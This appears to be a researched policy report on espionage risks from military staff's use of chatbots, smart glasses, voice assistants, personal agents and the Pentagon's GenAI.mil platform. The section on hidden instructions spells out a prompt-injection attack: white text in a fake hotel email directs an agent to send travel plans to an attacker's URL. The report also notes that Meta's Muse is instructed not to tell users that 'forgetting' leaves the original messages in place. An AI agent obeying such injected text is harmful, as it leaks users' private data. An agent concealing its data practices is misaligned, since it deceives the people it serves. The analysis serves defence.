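A false report of a leak can be useful to a hostile government too. Beginning in late 2025, a group of X accounts posted that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI says the claims were entirely false and the accounts were probably part of a Chinese influence network. The company has an interest in denying a breach, but it also showed that these accounts repeatedly promoted posts from the network. Few real users seem to have noticed the claims.

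Governments obtain conversations through the courts, and they are asking for them much more often. OpenAI, OpenAI and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page give these figures for three half-years:

| Period | Requests for content | Requests for other account data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

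In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, received two such requests in the same period and provided data for both. OpenAI's figures have probably grown partly because it has more users.

OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires American agencies to have a warrant or its equivalent to get the content of chats. Foreign governments usually have to go through a treaty or another official channel. OpenAI may sometimes answer a foreign order directly, but only if doing so is consistent with American law and international human rights norms. China is therefore unlikely to get an American officer's conversations by asking OpenAI. The company normally tells users before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids telling them, so an officer would often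 find out about a request.

Stealing the officer's password is easier than any of this. In 2023 the security company Group-IB found ChatGPT logins from more than 100,000 infected devices in stolen data that criminals were trading. The criminals got the logins by infecting users' computers with malware that copies passwords saved in the browser, not by breaking into OpenAI. Group-IB's figure does not show how many buyers used the logins, or whether any belonged to military staff. But a buyer who logs in can read every conversation the user has not deleted, along with saved files and memories. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, stops many of these attacks, and deleting old chats reduces what an intruder can read.

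### Working out a place, a job and a unit

A conversation can suggest which military unit a user belongs to even if it doesn't include their name or base. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to treat shin splints, complains about traffic on Ardennes Street after morning exercise, and wants help applying to become a "68W", the US Army's code for a combat medic. Ardennes Street runs through Fort Bragg in North Carolina, where the 82nd Airborne Division is headquartered. If the user later asks what to pack for a parachute refresher course, it's reasonable to guess that they belong to that division.

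A language model can make such a guess in seconds because it learned associations between such terms, places and occupations from its training text. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) describes the best-known experiment on this. Staab, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich collected the public comments of 520 Reddit users and had people work out facts such as the users' location, age, occupation and income. The researchers then gave the comments to nine language models and compared the models' guesses with the human answers.

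GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time and within three guesses about 95% of the time. One example mentions waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. The researchers estimated that the model did the work 240 times as fast as human investigators and at a hundredth of the cost.

The researchers could score a guess only where a person had already found an answer in the comments, so the 85% does not mean that a model can work out these facts about 85% of people. Reddit users also write for strangers, whereas people may be more open with a chatbot about their work and health. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, so an analyst could probably learn more from the same comments now.

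OpenAI's investigators made similar inferences about the Chinese users. The supposed Hong Kong consultants wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China instead of the traditional ones common in Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. In the June report, the investigators linked another group to China's public security system, partly because of the vocabulary in its requests, such as those to assess the risk of protests and petitions. They could not identify the institution the group worked for.

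A foreign service that stole a large file of prompts could have a model sort them this way, first picking out probable soldiers and then guessing where they are based. The account details would often include their names. If they didn't, the service might be able to identify the soldiers with the method that Lermen and colleagues tested on Hacker News users.

Removing names before pasting a text into a chatbot gives only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that deletes names, places and other obvious identifiers. GPT-4 made more mistakes on the edited comments but still inferred many of the facts, because the tool left in clues such as "hook turn". A soldier who takes the unit's name out of a memo may still leave in a job code, a street or the date of a parachute course.

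## Voice assistants, camera glasses and personal agents

A soldier can edit a memo before pasting it into a chatbot, but voice assistants, camera glasses and personal agents can collect speech, pictures and messages without the user deciding each time what to send. No case has come to light of a foreign intelligence service using any of them against military staff, so the argument for restricting them rests on how they work.

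### Voice assistants

An assistant such as Siri or Alexa waits for a wake word, like "Hey Siri". A small program on the phone or speaker continuously analyses the surrounding sound, a second or two at a time, and scores how closely it matches the wake word. The device normally overwrites the sound moments later. If the score is high enough, the device records what follows and, in the usual design, sends it to the company's servers. Some newer devices handle many requests themselves.

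Voice assistants make accidental recordings because manufacturers set the threshold for detecting the wake phrase low enough to work in a noisy room, so a similar phrase in a conversation or on television can also trigger them. If a phone did this once a week, its owner might never notice, but a headquarters with 500 such phones would produce about 70 accidental recordings a day. Most would contain a few seconds of small talk, though each would belong to an account that probably has a name on it.

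Companies have also paid people to listen to recordings. In July 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported that contractors were transcribing Google Assistant recordings to improve its speech recognition. A contractor let VRT hear more than 1,000 of them, and in 153 nobody had clearly said the wake word. The Guardian reported the same month that Apple's contractors regularly heard private conversations that Siri had recorded by accident. Apple suspended the reviews and later limited them to users who opted in. Neither report involved a foreign intelligence service, but the VRT case shows that a reviewer can pass recordings to an outsider.

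Dana Thayer, who runs information protection at the 104th Fighter Wing in Massachusetts, believes that the devices listen to more than the wake word. *Meta AI Glasses* (Thayer, 2026), an article written for the wing, says it is no coincidence when people see advertisements for a product they have just discussed. The article gives no evidence for this, and advertisers can often guess what people want from their location and browsing records. A wake-word detector does have to process every sound, but processing sound is different from storing it.

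The military protects classified conversations mainly by keeping microphones out of the room. Across the American armed forces, staff may not take phones, smartwatches or fitness trackers into classified spaces, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force bans Meta AI glasses over OPSEC concerns*. This rule works whatever the phone's settings, because a phone left outside cannot record the meeting.

Outside classified spaces, the rules that the services have described to reporters do not single out voice assistants. The Air Force limits earpieces and Bluetooth devices in uniform to official duties, with exceptions such as public transport and exercise, according to its *Air Force announces updates to dress and appearance regulation*. The limit makes it harder to talk to an assistant through earbuds, but it does not affect a smart speaker in the kitchen where an officer takes a work call.

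### Camera glasses

Meta's AI glasses look like ordinary spectacles but contain a camera and microphones. The wearer can take pictures, film, or ask the built-in assistant about what is in view. So the assistant can answer, the glasses send a picture of the scene to Meta's servers through the wearer's phone. The AI features are on by default, and Meta stores voice recordings until the user deletes them, according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force bans smart glasses for troops in uniform*.

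Meta says the assistant in its glasses activates when it detects the wake word, whereas Thayer wrote that constant audio and video capture is a core feature of such glasses. Continuous filming would also quickly drain their small batteries. A deliberate recording can still capture more than the wearer intended. An airman who films a friend in a hangar also films the aircraft in the background, and Thayer's wing was switching to the F-35, a stealth fighter with sensitive components.

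Thayer also worried about guards who wear the glasses while checking identity cards and medical staff who wear them while handling health records. A guard's video could show names, faces and the steps for getting through the gate. Much of this is not classified, but some is controlled unclassified information, which staff may not store or send on personal devices.

Bystanders have little control over what camera glasses record. A small light on the frame shows when Meta's glasses are recording, but someone across a room may miss it. People can use the glasses with apps that gather information about passers-by, according to SC Media's *DEF CON bans Meta smart glasses due to privacy concerns* (2026). Someone outside a base could use face recognition to identify people leaving it. A phone camera would also work, but holding one up at the gate is more likely to attract attention.

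In early 2026 only the Air Force had an explicit ban:

| Service | Rule that applies to smart glasses |
|---|---|
| Air Force | No smart glasses with photo, video or AI capabilities in uniform, from 9 January 2026 |
| Space Force | No explicit ban; Bluetooth devices allowed in uniform for official duties or as base commanders decide |
| Navy | No explicit ban; no Bluetooth or hands-free devices in uniform without authorisation |
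| Marine Corps | No explicit ban; commanders regulate any device that stores, records or transmits data |
| Army | No ban if the glasses meet uniform and device rules, which local commanders can adjust |

The Air Force put its ban in a dress regulation, so it does not apply to an airman in civilian clothes or to a civilian employee. The commander of the 104th Fighter Wing extended the ban to both groups at his base. The Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's question about whether it was considering a ban for all the services.

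Some civilian institutions have instead written rules that apply to the workplace. In August 2026 the immigration agency ICE barred employees from wearing Meta glasses at work, as Bell (2026) reported in *ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses while they work, official memo warns*. The British Parliament's ban on wearables with cameras takes effect on 7 December but exempts phones and current smartwatches, according to The News International's *Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses face ban across UK Parliament estate* (2026).

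The Army is recording its own mechanics. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told soldiers in January that it wanted to film 1,000 hours of vehicle maintenance through Meta's glasses and train an AI system to guide repairs. He said an earlier attempt to develop a similar device had wasted a billion dollars. In 2025, Meta staff wore the company's Aria glasses at a training facility at Fort Lee, Virginia, and recorded the work, the workspace layout and how people used their tools.

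These trials are consistent with the Air Force's reasoning. The Army can choose a workshop with nothing secret in it and agree terms for the footage, whereas an airman with privately owned glasses accepts Meta's consumer terms and may walk into any unrestricted part of a base. But the Army's spokesman is not reported to have said who holds the recordings.

### Personal agents

A personal agent is an AI program that carries out tasks in its user's accounts. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and extended them to its cheaper Plus subscription on 2 December. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill or a scheduling clash before the user asks. It can also arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

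A ChatGPT dot works across the apps a user connects, such as a mailbox and a calendar. It can also sign in to websites with saved passwords. Once the user approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Keeping the password in the password manager 1Password hides it from the AI model but does not protect the contents of the account. In the United States, Plus users can also approve purchases inside ChatGPT, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026).

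A chatbot account mostly contains what its owner chose to type or upload. An agent with access to a mailbox can also read years of receipts, bookings and messages, including messages from people who never agreed to share anything with an AI company.

Meta's agent, Muse, organises such material into profiles. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions and found that every hour the agent updates files on its users and the people they mention, including people who do not use Muse. The files record how people met, what they argue about and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Without such files, a foreign recruiter would have to work much of this out by hand. A soldier who avoids Muse may still appear in a spouse's files.

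Meta did not dispute the findings. The company says that it runs each user's agent on a separate virtual computer in its cloud, that it does not share the data with its advertising system, and that users decide how much access to give. In TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, the writer complained that the agent had gone beyond what they had allowed, though this is one person's account. Meta also planned to offer encryption that would prevent even the company from reading the data, but had not introduced it by early October.

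Users can ask Muse to export a copy of its files. An intruder who took over the account might be able to do the same and get both the profiles and the messages behind them. Telling Muse to forget something does not necessarily erase the original message, and TIME found that Muse is instructed not to mention this.

### One officer's booking, calendar and message

Suppose an American officer connects an agent to a private mailbox, calendar and messaging app in late January. The agent finds three items:

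| Item | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Booking for one seat from Savannah to Bucharest on 9 February, with no return flight | The officer is going to Romania | Why, and for how long |
| Calendar entry for 2 February: "Advance party, both battalion supply officers" | Part of a unit is preparing to move | Where and when |
| Message from the officer's sister: "I can have the kids until October. Glad Dan's lot don't fly until the 23rd." | The officer will be away for months, and another group leaves later | Who is in the group, and where it is going |

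Someone with all three items could conclude that the officer is flying to Romania to prepare for a larger group, which will follow two weeks later and stay until about October. If both battalions are going, the group could number more than a thousand people. A foreign intelligence service that read them on 2 February would have three weeks' notice of the main departure.

The conclusion could still be wrong, because Dan may belong to another unit or the battalions may only be lending equipment. But the service would know which airport to watch and on which dates, and could look for the same phones in advertising data at both ends of the journey. A hotel confirmation in the mailbox would also show where the advance party planned to stay.

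In the earlier example of the sergeant with two kitbags, an analyst had to combine a fitness record, a friend's photograph and a chatbot prompt from three sources. The officer's agent can access everything in one place. It may even have drawn the conclusion already. For example, to move a dental appointment, it may have noted that the officer will be away from 9 February to October.

### Instructions hidden in a message

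An attacker may be able to get this information without the officer's password by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. This technique, called prompt injection, works because the agent's model receives the user's request and the text it reads as the same kind of input, and cannot always distinguish the two. In NIST's tests, agents built on DeepSeek's model were especially likely to follow such instructions.

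For example, the officer might receive a fake hotel confirmation with a line of white text on a white background. The line is an instruction to look up the guest's travel plans, add them to the end of a web address and open that address. If the agent follows it, the attacker's server records the address, including the travel plans, without the officer having to click on anything.

The attack needs an agent that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send something out. Meta, which lists leaks of private data among the known results of prompt injection, advises developers to give an agent no more than two such abilities at once without human supervision. An agent that reads email and books flights needs all three, so the user's approvals become an important safeguard, but they help only if the user notices that something is wrong with the request.

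Prompt injection sometimes got past Muse's guardrails in tests before its launch, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi. Meta uses a second agent, Sentinel, to monitor what the main agent does online. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode for the few users who need extra protection against prompt injection (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*). An officer who handles deployment plans would be an obvious candidate for this mode.

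### Rules on personal agents

China acted early on personal agents. In March 2026 its authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies against installing OpenClaw, a popular agent that can clear inboxes and check users in for flights, on office computers. Some employees also could not install it on personal phones that used their employer's network, according to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that the ban extended to the families of military personnel. The Ministry of State Security then published a safety manual warning that attackers could use the agent to take over a device and steal its data, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026).

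The Pentagon does not appear to have published any guidance on personal agents. It does prohibit using personal accounts for official business that involves controlled unclassified information. That rule might cover the officer's calendar entry, depending on the meeting's subject, but it would not cover the sister's message. Even if the officer never installed an agent, the sister could connect her own messages to Muse, which might then add the officer's absence to its files.

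## Approved chatbots and prompt rules: the American and Chinese militaries

The Pentagon may have no published guidance on personal agents, but since December 2025 it has offered GenAI.mil as an official alternative to public chatbots. Service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI models on the website for unclassified work. In July 2026 the Chinese military's newspaper recommended a different approach, in which soldiers keep the public AI apps on their phones and learn what to leave out of their prompts.

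### GenAI.mil, December 2025 to September 2026

Many staff first heard of GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, when a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their work computers. People in one Army office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers, a senior official said in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sent a memo the same day telling all staff to log in and make the site part of their daily work, according to Lawfare.

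The site opened with one model, a government version of Google's Gemini. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) promised free training in its announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). But about a week later, staff told DefenseScoop that they had received no formal training or detailed guide, only an instruction not to upload personal data. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the site until someone explained what it was for. An infantry corporal who had used only commercial chatbots before was already writing his company's standard procedures with the site.

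Other models arrived later than officials had predicted. In January, Hegseth said that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would go live that month, according to Air University. OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would join the site, and in June one of its officials expected a launch in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government became available on 31 August.

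The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon refused these terms and declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled in late August that the declaration was illegal, but Claude was not part of the expansion a few days later.

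By early February, 1.1 million people had used GenAI.mil, DefenseScoop reported. By the end of August, the Department of War counted more than 1.7 million users among its more than 3 million staff. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day. He said there were roughly 80,000 users at the start of the second Trump administration (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That figure probably covers only official tools, because officials could not count people who used public chatbots on their own phones.

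The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another official. That figure conflicts with Mazol's total of 1.7 million unless Mazol's was out of date. It may have been, because the Pentagon had published the same 1.7 million total three weeks earlier.

Most users do not seem to rely on the site much. In June the Pentagon's AI office reported 1.6 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in six months. Even if the total was 90 million, users averaged only about two prompts a week each.

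### What Impact Level 5 means for a prompt

The Pentagon rates cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government are all accredited at Impact Level 5, the highest rating for unclassified data. Staff may therefore give them controlled unclassified information (CUI), which can include contract drafts, personnel evaluations and maintenance schedules. They may not enter classified information, although Mazol said the Pentagon would also put advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks.

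If a supply officer pasted a CUI memo about truck parts into a personal ChatGPT account to shorten it, the memo would go to OpenAI's ordinary servers under the company's consumer terms. In ChatGPT Mil, according to OpenAI, the memo stays in a government environment, so someone who stole the password to the officer's personal account would not find it there. The Pentagon's cloud rules generally require Level 5 data to remain in the United States or on military premises, on equipment that serves only government customers.

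The rating does not fully determine who can read the memo, because a cloud service needs engineers to maintain it. In July 2025 the news site ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, including some at Level 5. Their American supervisors often lacked the skill to judge their work. Microsoft said it would end the practice. The case shows that data stored in the United States can still be exposed to people abroad, though there is no sign of a similar arrangement on GenAI.mil.

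Service members told DefenseScoop that they did not know who inside the Pentagon could read their prompts, and some worried about the lack of clear guidance on how long the site kept them. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) applies the rules on official records, privacy and freedom of information to the Army's AI products. If a prompt counts as an official record, the Army has to keep it for as long as those rules require, even if the officer would prefer to delete it.

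Whether a company may train models on prompts depends mainly on its contract. OpenAI says it will not use data from ChatGPT Mil to train or improve its public or commercial models, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*. That promise seems to allow OpenAI to train a model on military prompts for use only by the military. Such a model might reveal one unit's details to another, but not to the public. The Pentagon's announcements of the three products do not mention training on prompts.

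### The soldier who wanted a training plan

A soldier in the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under Chinese military command, had stopped improving in some of his training tests, so during a break he decided to ask an AI app on his phone for help. 何 and 陈 (2026) tell this story in *莫让"AI帮手"成泄密缺口* ("Don't let your 'AI helper' become a source of leaks"), an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily.

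The soldier, called Xiao Lin in the article, served in a unit in Guangxi, a region on the border with Vietnam. He thought a more detailed question would get a more accurate answer, so he planned to enter the training requirements, the test rules and his own weaknesses, and asked his comrades whether to add anything else. His platoon leader, Chen, saw phrases on the screen about the standard for a 5 km armed cross-country run and the detailed scoring rules, and stopped him. Chen said that someone who pieced such questions together might work out how hard the unit trained and what standards it had to meet.

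Lin was about to delete the app, but Chen told him to keep it. Chen said Lin could ask it about methods and principles, such as how to breathe on a 5 km run, as long as he left out military information.

Lin later described the incident in a class on secrecy. The unit drew up ten things to think about before using AI and ten things to check before typing, and printed them on a card for its soldiers. It also gave them online lessons on what they could and could not ask AI. Lin is now one of several soldiers who remind others to use AI safely, and his results in some tests have improved markedly.

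This is an instructive story in state media and does not evaluate the card. 何 and 陈 do not list the twenty checks, name the app or report whether soldiers followed the card. They also don't say how many risky prompts there were before and after the unit introduced it. Chen caught the mistake only because Lin had asked for advice while Chen was nearby, whereas a soldier typing alone would have had to remember the card.

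The article describes one unit, so it does not show that the Chinese military relies only on prompt rules. The South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that Chinese military hospitals were running DeepSeek's models on their own servers.

### What an analyst could learn from many prompts

The table contrasts risky prompts of the kind Lin had in mind with safer ones. The figures and dates are invented.

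| Risky prompt | Safer prompt | What many risky prompts could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "We have to run 5 km with a rifle and 15 kg in 26 minutes" | "How can I run faster with a load?" | The unit's standard, and when it changes |
| "I took 27:30 because my legs gave out on the hills" | "How can I strengthen my legs for hills?" | Where soldiers struggle |
| "Our test is on 20 August" | "How much can I improve in six weeks?" | The unit's training calendar |

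Suppose a foreign intelligence service stole 400 of the risky prompts, all from users in Guangxi. If 350 of the prompts mentioned a limit of 26 minutes, an analyst could be fairly sure that was the standard. The soldiers' fitness would be harder to judge. Even if 280 users wrote that they were too slow, an analyst could not conclude that 70% of the force would fail, because soldiers who pass easily have less reason to ask for help.

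Changes over time might reveal more. If the load that soldiers mentioned rose from 15 to 25 kg in one spring, the analyst might suspect new equipment or a new task and look for other evidence. A fitness standard alone reveals little, and the US Army publishes its own. The habit of giving every detail is more dangerous in questions about travel. The sergeant with two kitbags could have asked about an airline's baggage rules without mentioning Warsaw or the 14th.

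Safer prompts can still reveal information about a unit. Suppose fifty users who normally connect from the same town ask in one week how to run at an altitude of 4,000 metres. Each asks only about a method, as Chen advised, but together the questions suggest that a unit is about to move to the mountains. The app's maker may also have the users' phone numbers and internet addresses, even if they follow the card's advice on wording.

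A prompt rule is also of little use when the user needs help with a particular document. The supply officer could ask a public chatbot for general advice on shortening memos, but would have to paste in the memo to get it shortened. An approved platform is better suited to this work.

### Whether an approved tool replaces unapproved ones

Emilia Probasco, a Navy veteran and former Pentagon official, argued that GenAI.mil probably improved security. According to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, she said some of the workforce had "probably" been using AI on home computers and now had a safer place to experiment. Some of DefenseScoop's sources said personnel had been using commercial models for tasks such as awards packages and performance reviews. The Pentagon does not appear to have published figures showing whether they stopped.

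The closest evidence comes from companies. Netskope, which sells network security, monitored how its customers' employees used AI. Over about a year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%. The number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period, so the fall in share does not necessarily mean that fewer people used personal accounts.

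In a company that began with 100 AI users, 78 would have used personal accounts. A year later, the company would have 300 AI users, 141 of them (47%) on personal accounts. The number using personal accounts would nearly double, even though their share fell sharply. This is a rough estimate because it combines averages from different companies.

Netskope's figures also do not show how much of the shift the approved accounts caused. Nine in ten organisations were blocking at least some AI apps, which could have pushed employees towards managed accounts. The share using both kinds of account rose from 4% to 9%, so some people kept their personal chatbot after getting an official one.

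When Microsoft asked British employees why they used unapproved AI tools, 41% said they were used to them in their private lives, and 28% said their company offered no approved option. An official chatbot addresses the second reason but not necessarily the first. In another survey, reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs.

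Government employees are not much more cautious than other workers. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27% of government professionals admitted using AI tools their organisation had not approved, compared with 34% across all industries. The survey did not single out military staff, and some respondents may have been reluctant to admit breaking a rule. CISA's acting director sought permission to use ChatGPT even though his department had built its own chatbot.

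Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless advises organisations to provide secure, approved alternatives, because employees often turn to other tools when the official ones are inadequate or the rules are too strict. Simply banning AI tools is unlikely to work, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'*. The advice reflects a sensible view of people's motives, but it does not show how much an approved tool would reduce leaks in an army.

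The Pentagon could find out more by comparing connections from its networks to public chatbots before and after December 2025. Those records would not include private phones, so it would also need an anonymous survey. The Pentagon put GenAI.mil on government desktops, but a soldier with a question like Lin's is more likely to ask it on a phone during a break.

### The security policy and training that Congress required

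In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets Pentagon staff and contractors, warned that unauthorised AI tools could cause leaks. Congress has also told the Pentagon to assess the cybersecurity risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*.

Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 defence act gave the Pentagon 180 days to write an AI security policy, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026). The deadline fell in mid-June, by which time GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users.

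The policy must cover systems throughout their working life, including staff training. The Congressional Research Service lists counterfeit parts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) among the risks the policy must address. The policy must build on the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity rules, so it could apply familiar controls, such as limits on who may open a file, to saved prompts and AI agents.

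Section 1515 requires the Pentagon to include AI in its cybersecurity training. The training could reach staff who never open GenAI.mil, including those who use a public chatbot at home. Summaries of the section do not specify what the lessons must contain, so a course on fake voices and AI-written phishing emails might satisfy it without teaching anyone to write safer prompts. An instructor could easily add the Guangxi unit's method by showing soldiers a risky prompt and asking them to rewrite it.

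The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the handling of classified and controlled unclassified information across the government, acknowledged in March that agencies often adopted AI faster than they could develop guidance (ISOO, 2026).

### The critics' case and the reply

Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, argues that rapid adoption gives foreign intelligence services more opportunities because it creates more accounts and saved projects to steal. GenAI.mil also puts sensitive work from across the armed forces into the products of three suppliers: Google, OpenAI and Starshield AI, part of SpaceX. In Grok for Government, staff can save an office's knowledge in "playbooks" for others to use. A playbook could be more useful to a spy than many separate prompts.

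The agents that staff build on the platform add to this risk. Staff had created 100,000 of them by April and hundreds of thousands by late June. Like personal agents, these agents could be vulnerable to takeover and hidden instructions.

Cody also expects some of GenAI.mil's users to become careless, like the players of the video game War Thunder who have repeatedly posted restricted military documents on its forums to win arguments about weapons. People often disclose more to a conversational AI than to another person or a questionnaire, especially if it seems anonymous and nonjudgmental. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company sells AI systems to the military, told DefenseScoop that people naturally paste in too much to get a better answer, even on a military website, and Lin thought the same.

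Cody doubts that training can solve the problem, because no course can anticipate what millions of people will type. But Cody acknowledges that the platform had not caused a catastrophic breach.

Supporters of GenAI.mil can reply that its critics compare it with an office where nobody uses AI. Probasco's comparison with staff using chatbots at home is more realistic. Those staff already send prompts to a few large companies, often the ones that supply GenAI.mil, under consumer terms with weaker protection, so closing the platform would not spread the work among more suppliers. The War Thunder leaks also happened without a chatbot, so removing chatbots would not stop people from being careless.

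This reply is convincing for work that staff would otherwise have given to a public chatbot, but weaker for work they would have done themselves. If an officer who never used AI begins saving hundreds of CUI documents in ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon has a new collection of documents to protect. Its user numbers do not separate the two kinds of work, so outsiders cannot tell whether GenAI.mil has reduced the total risk.

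The effect on habits is also uncertain. The Department of War promotes ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience", which may persuade people to choose it over their personal accounts. But the resemblance could also cause mistakes, because an officer who pastes CUI into ChatGPT Mil at work every day may do the same in the consumer app on a phone in the evening.
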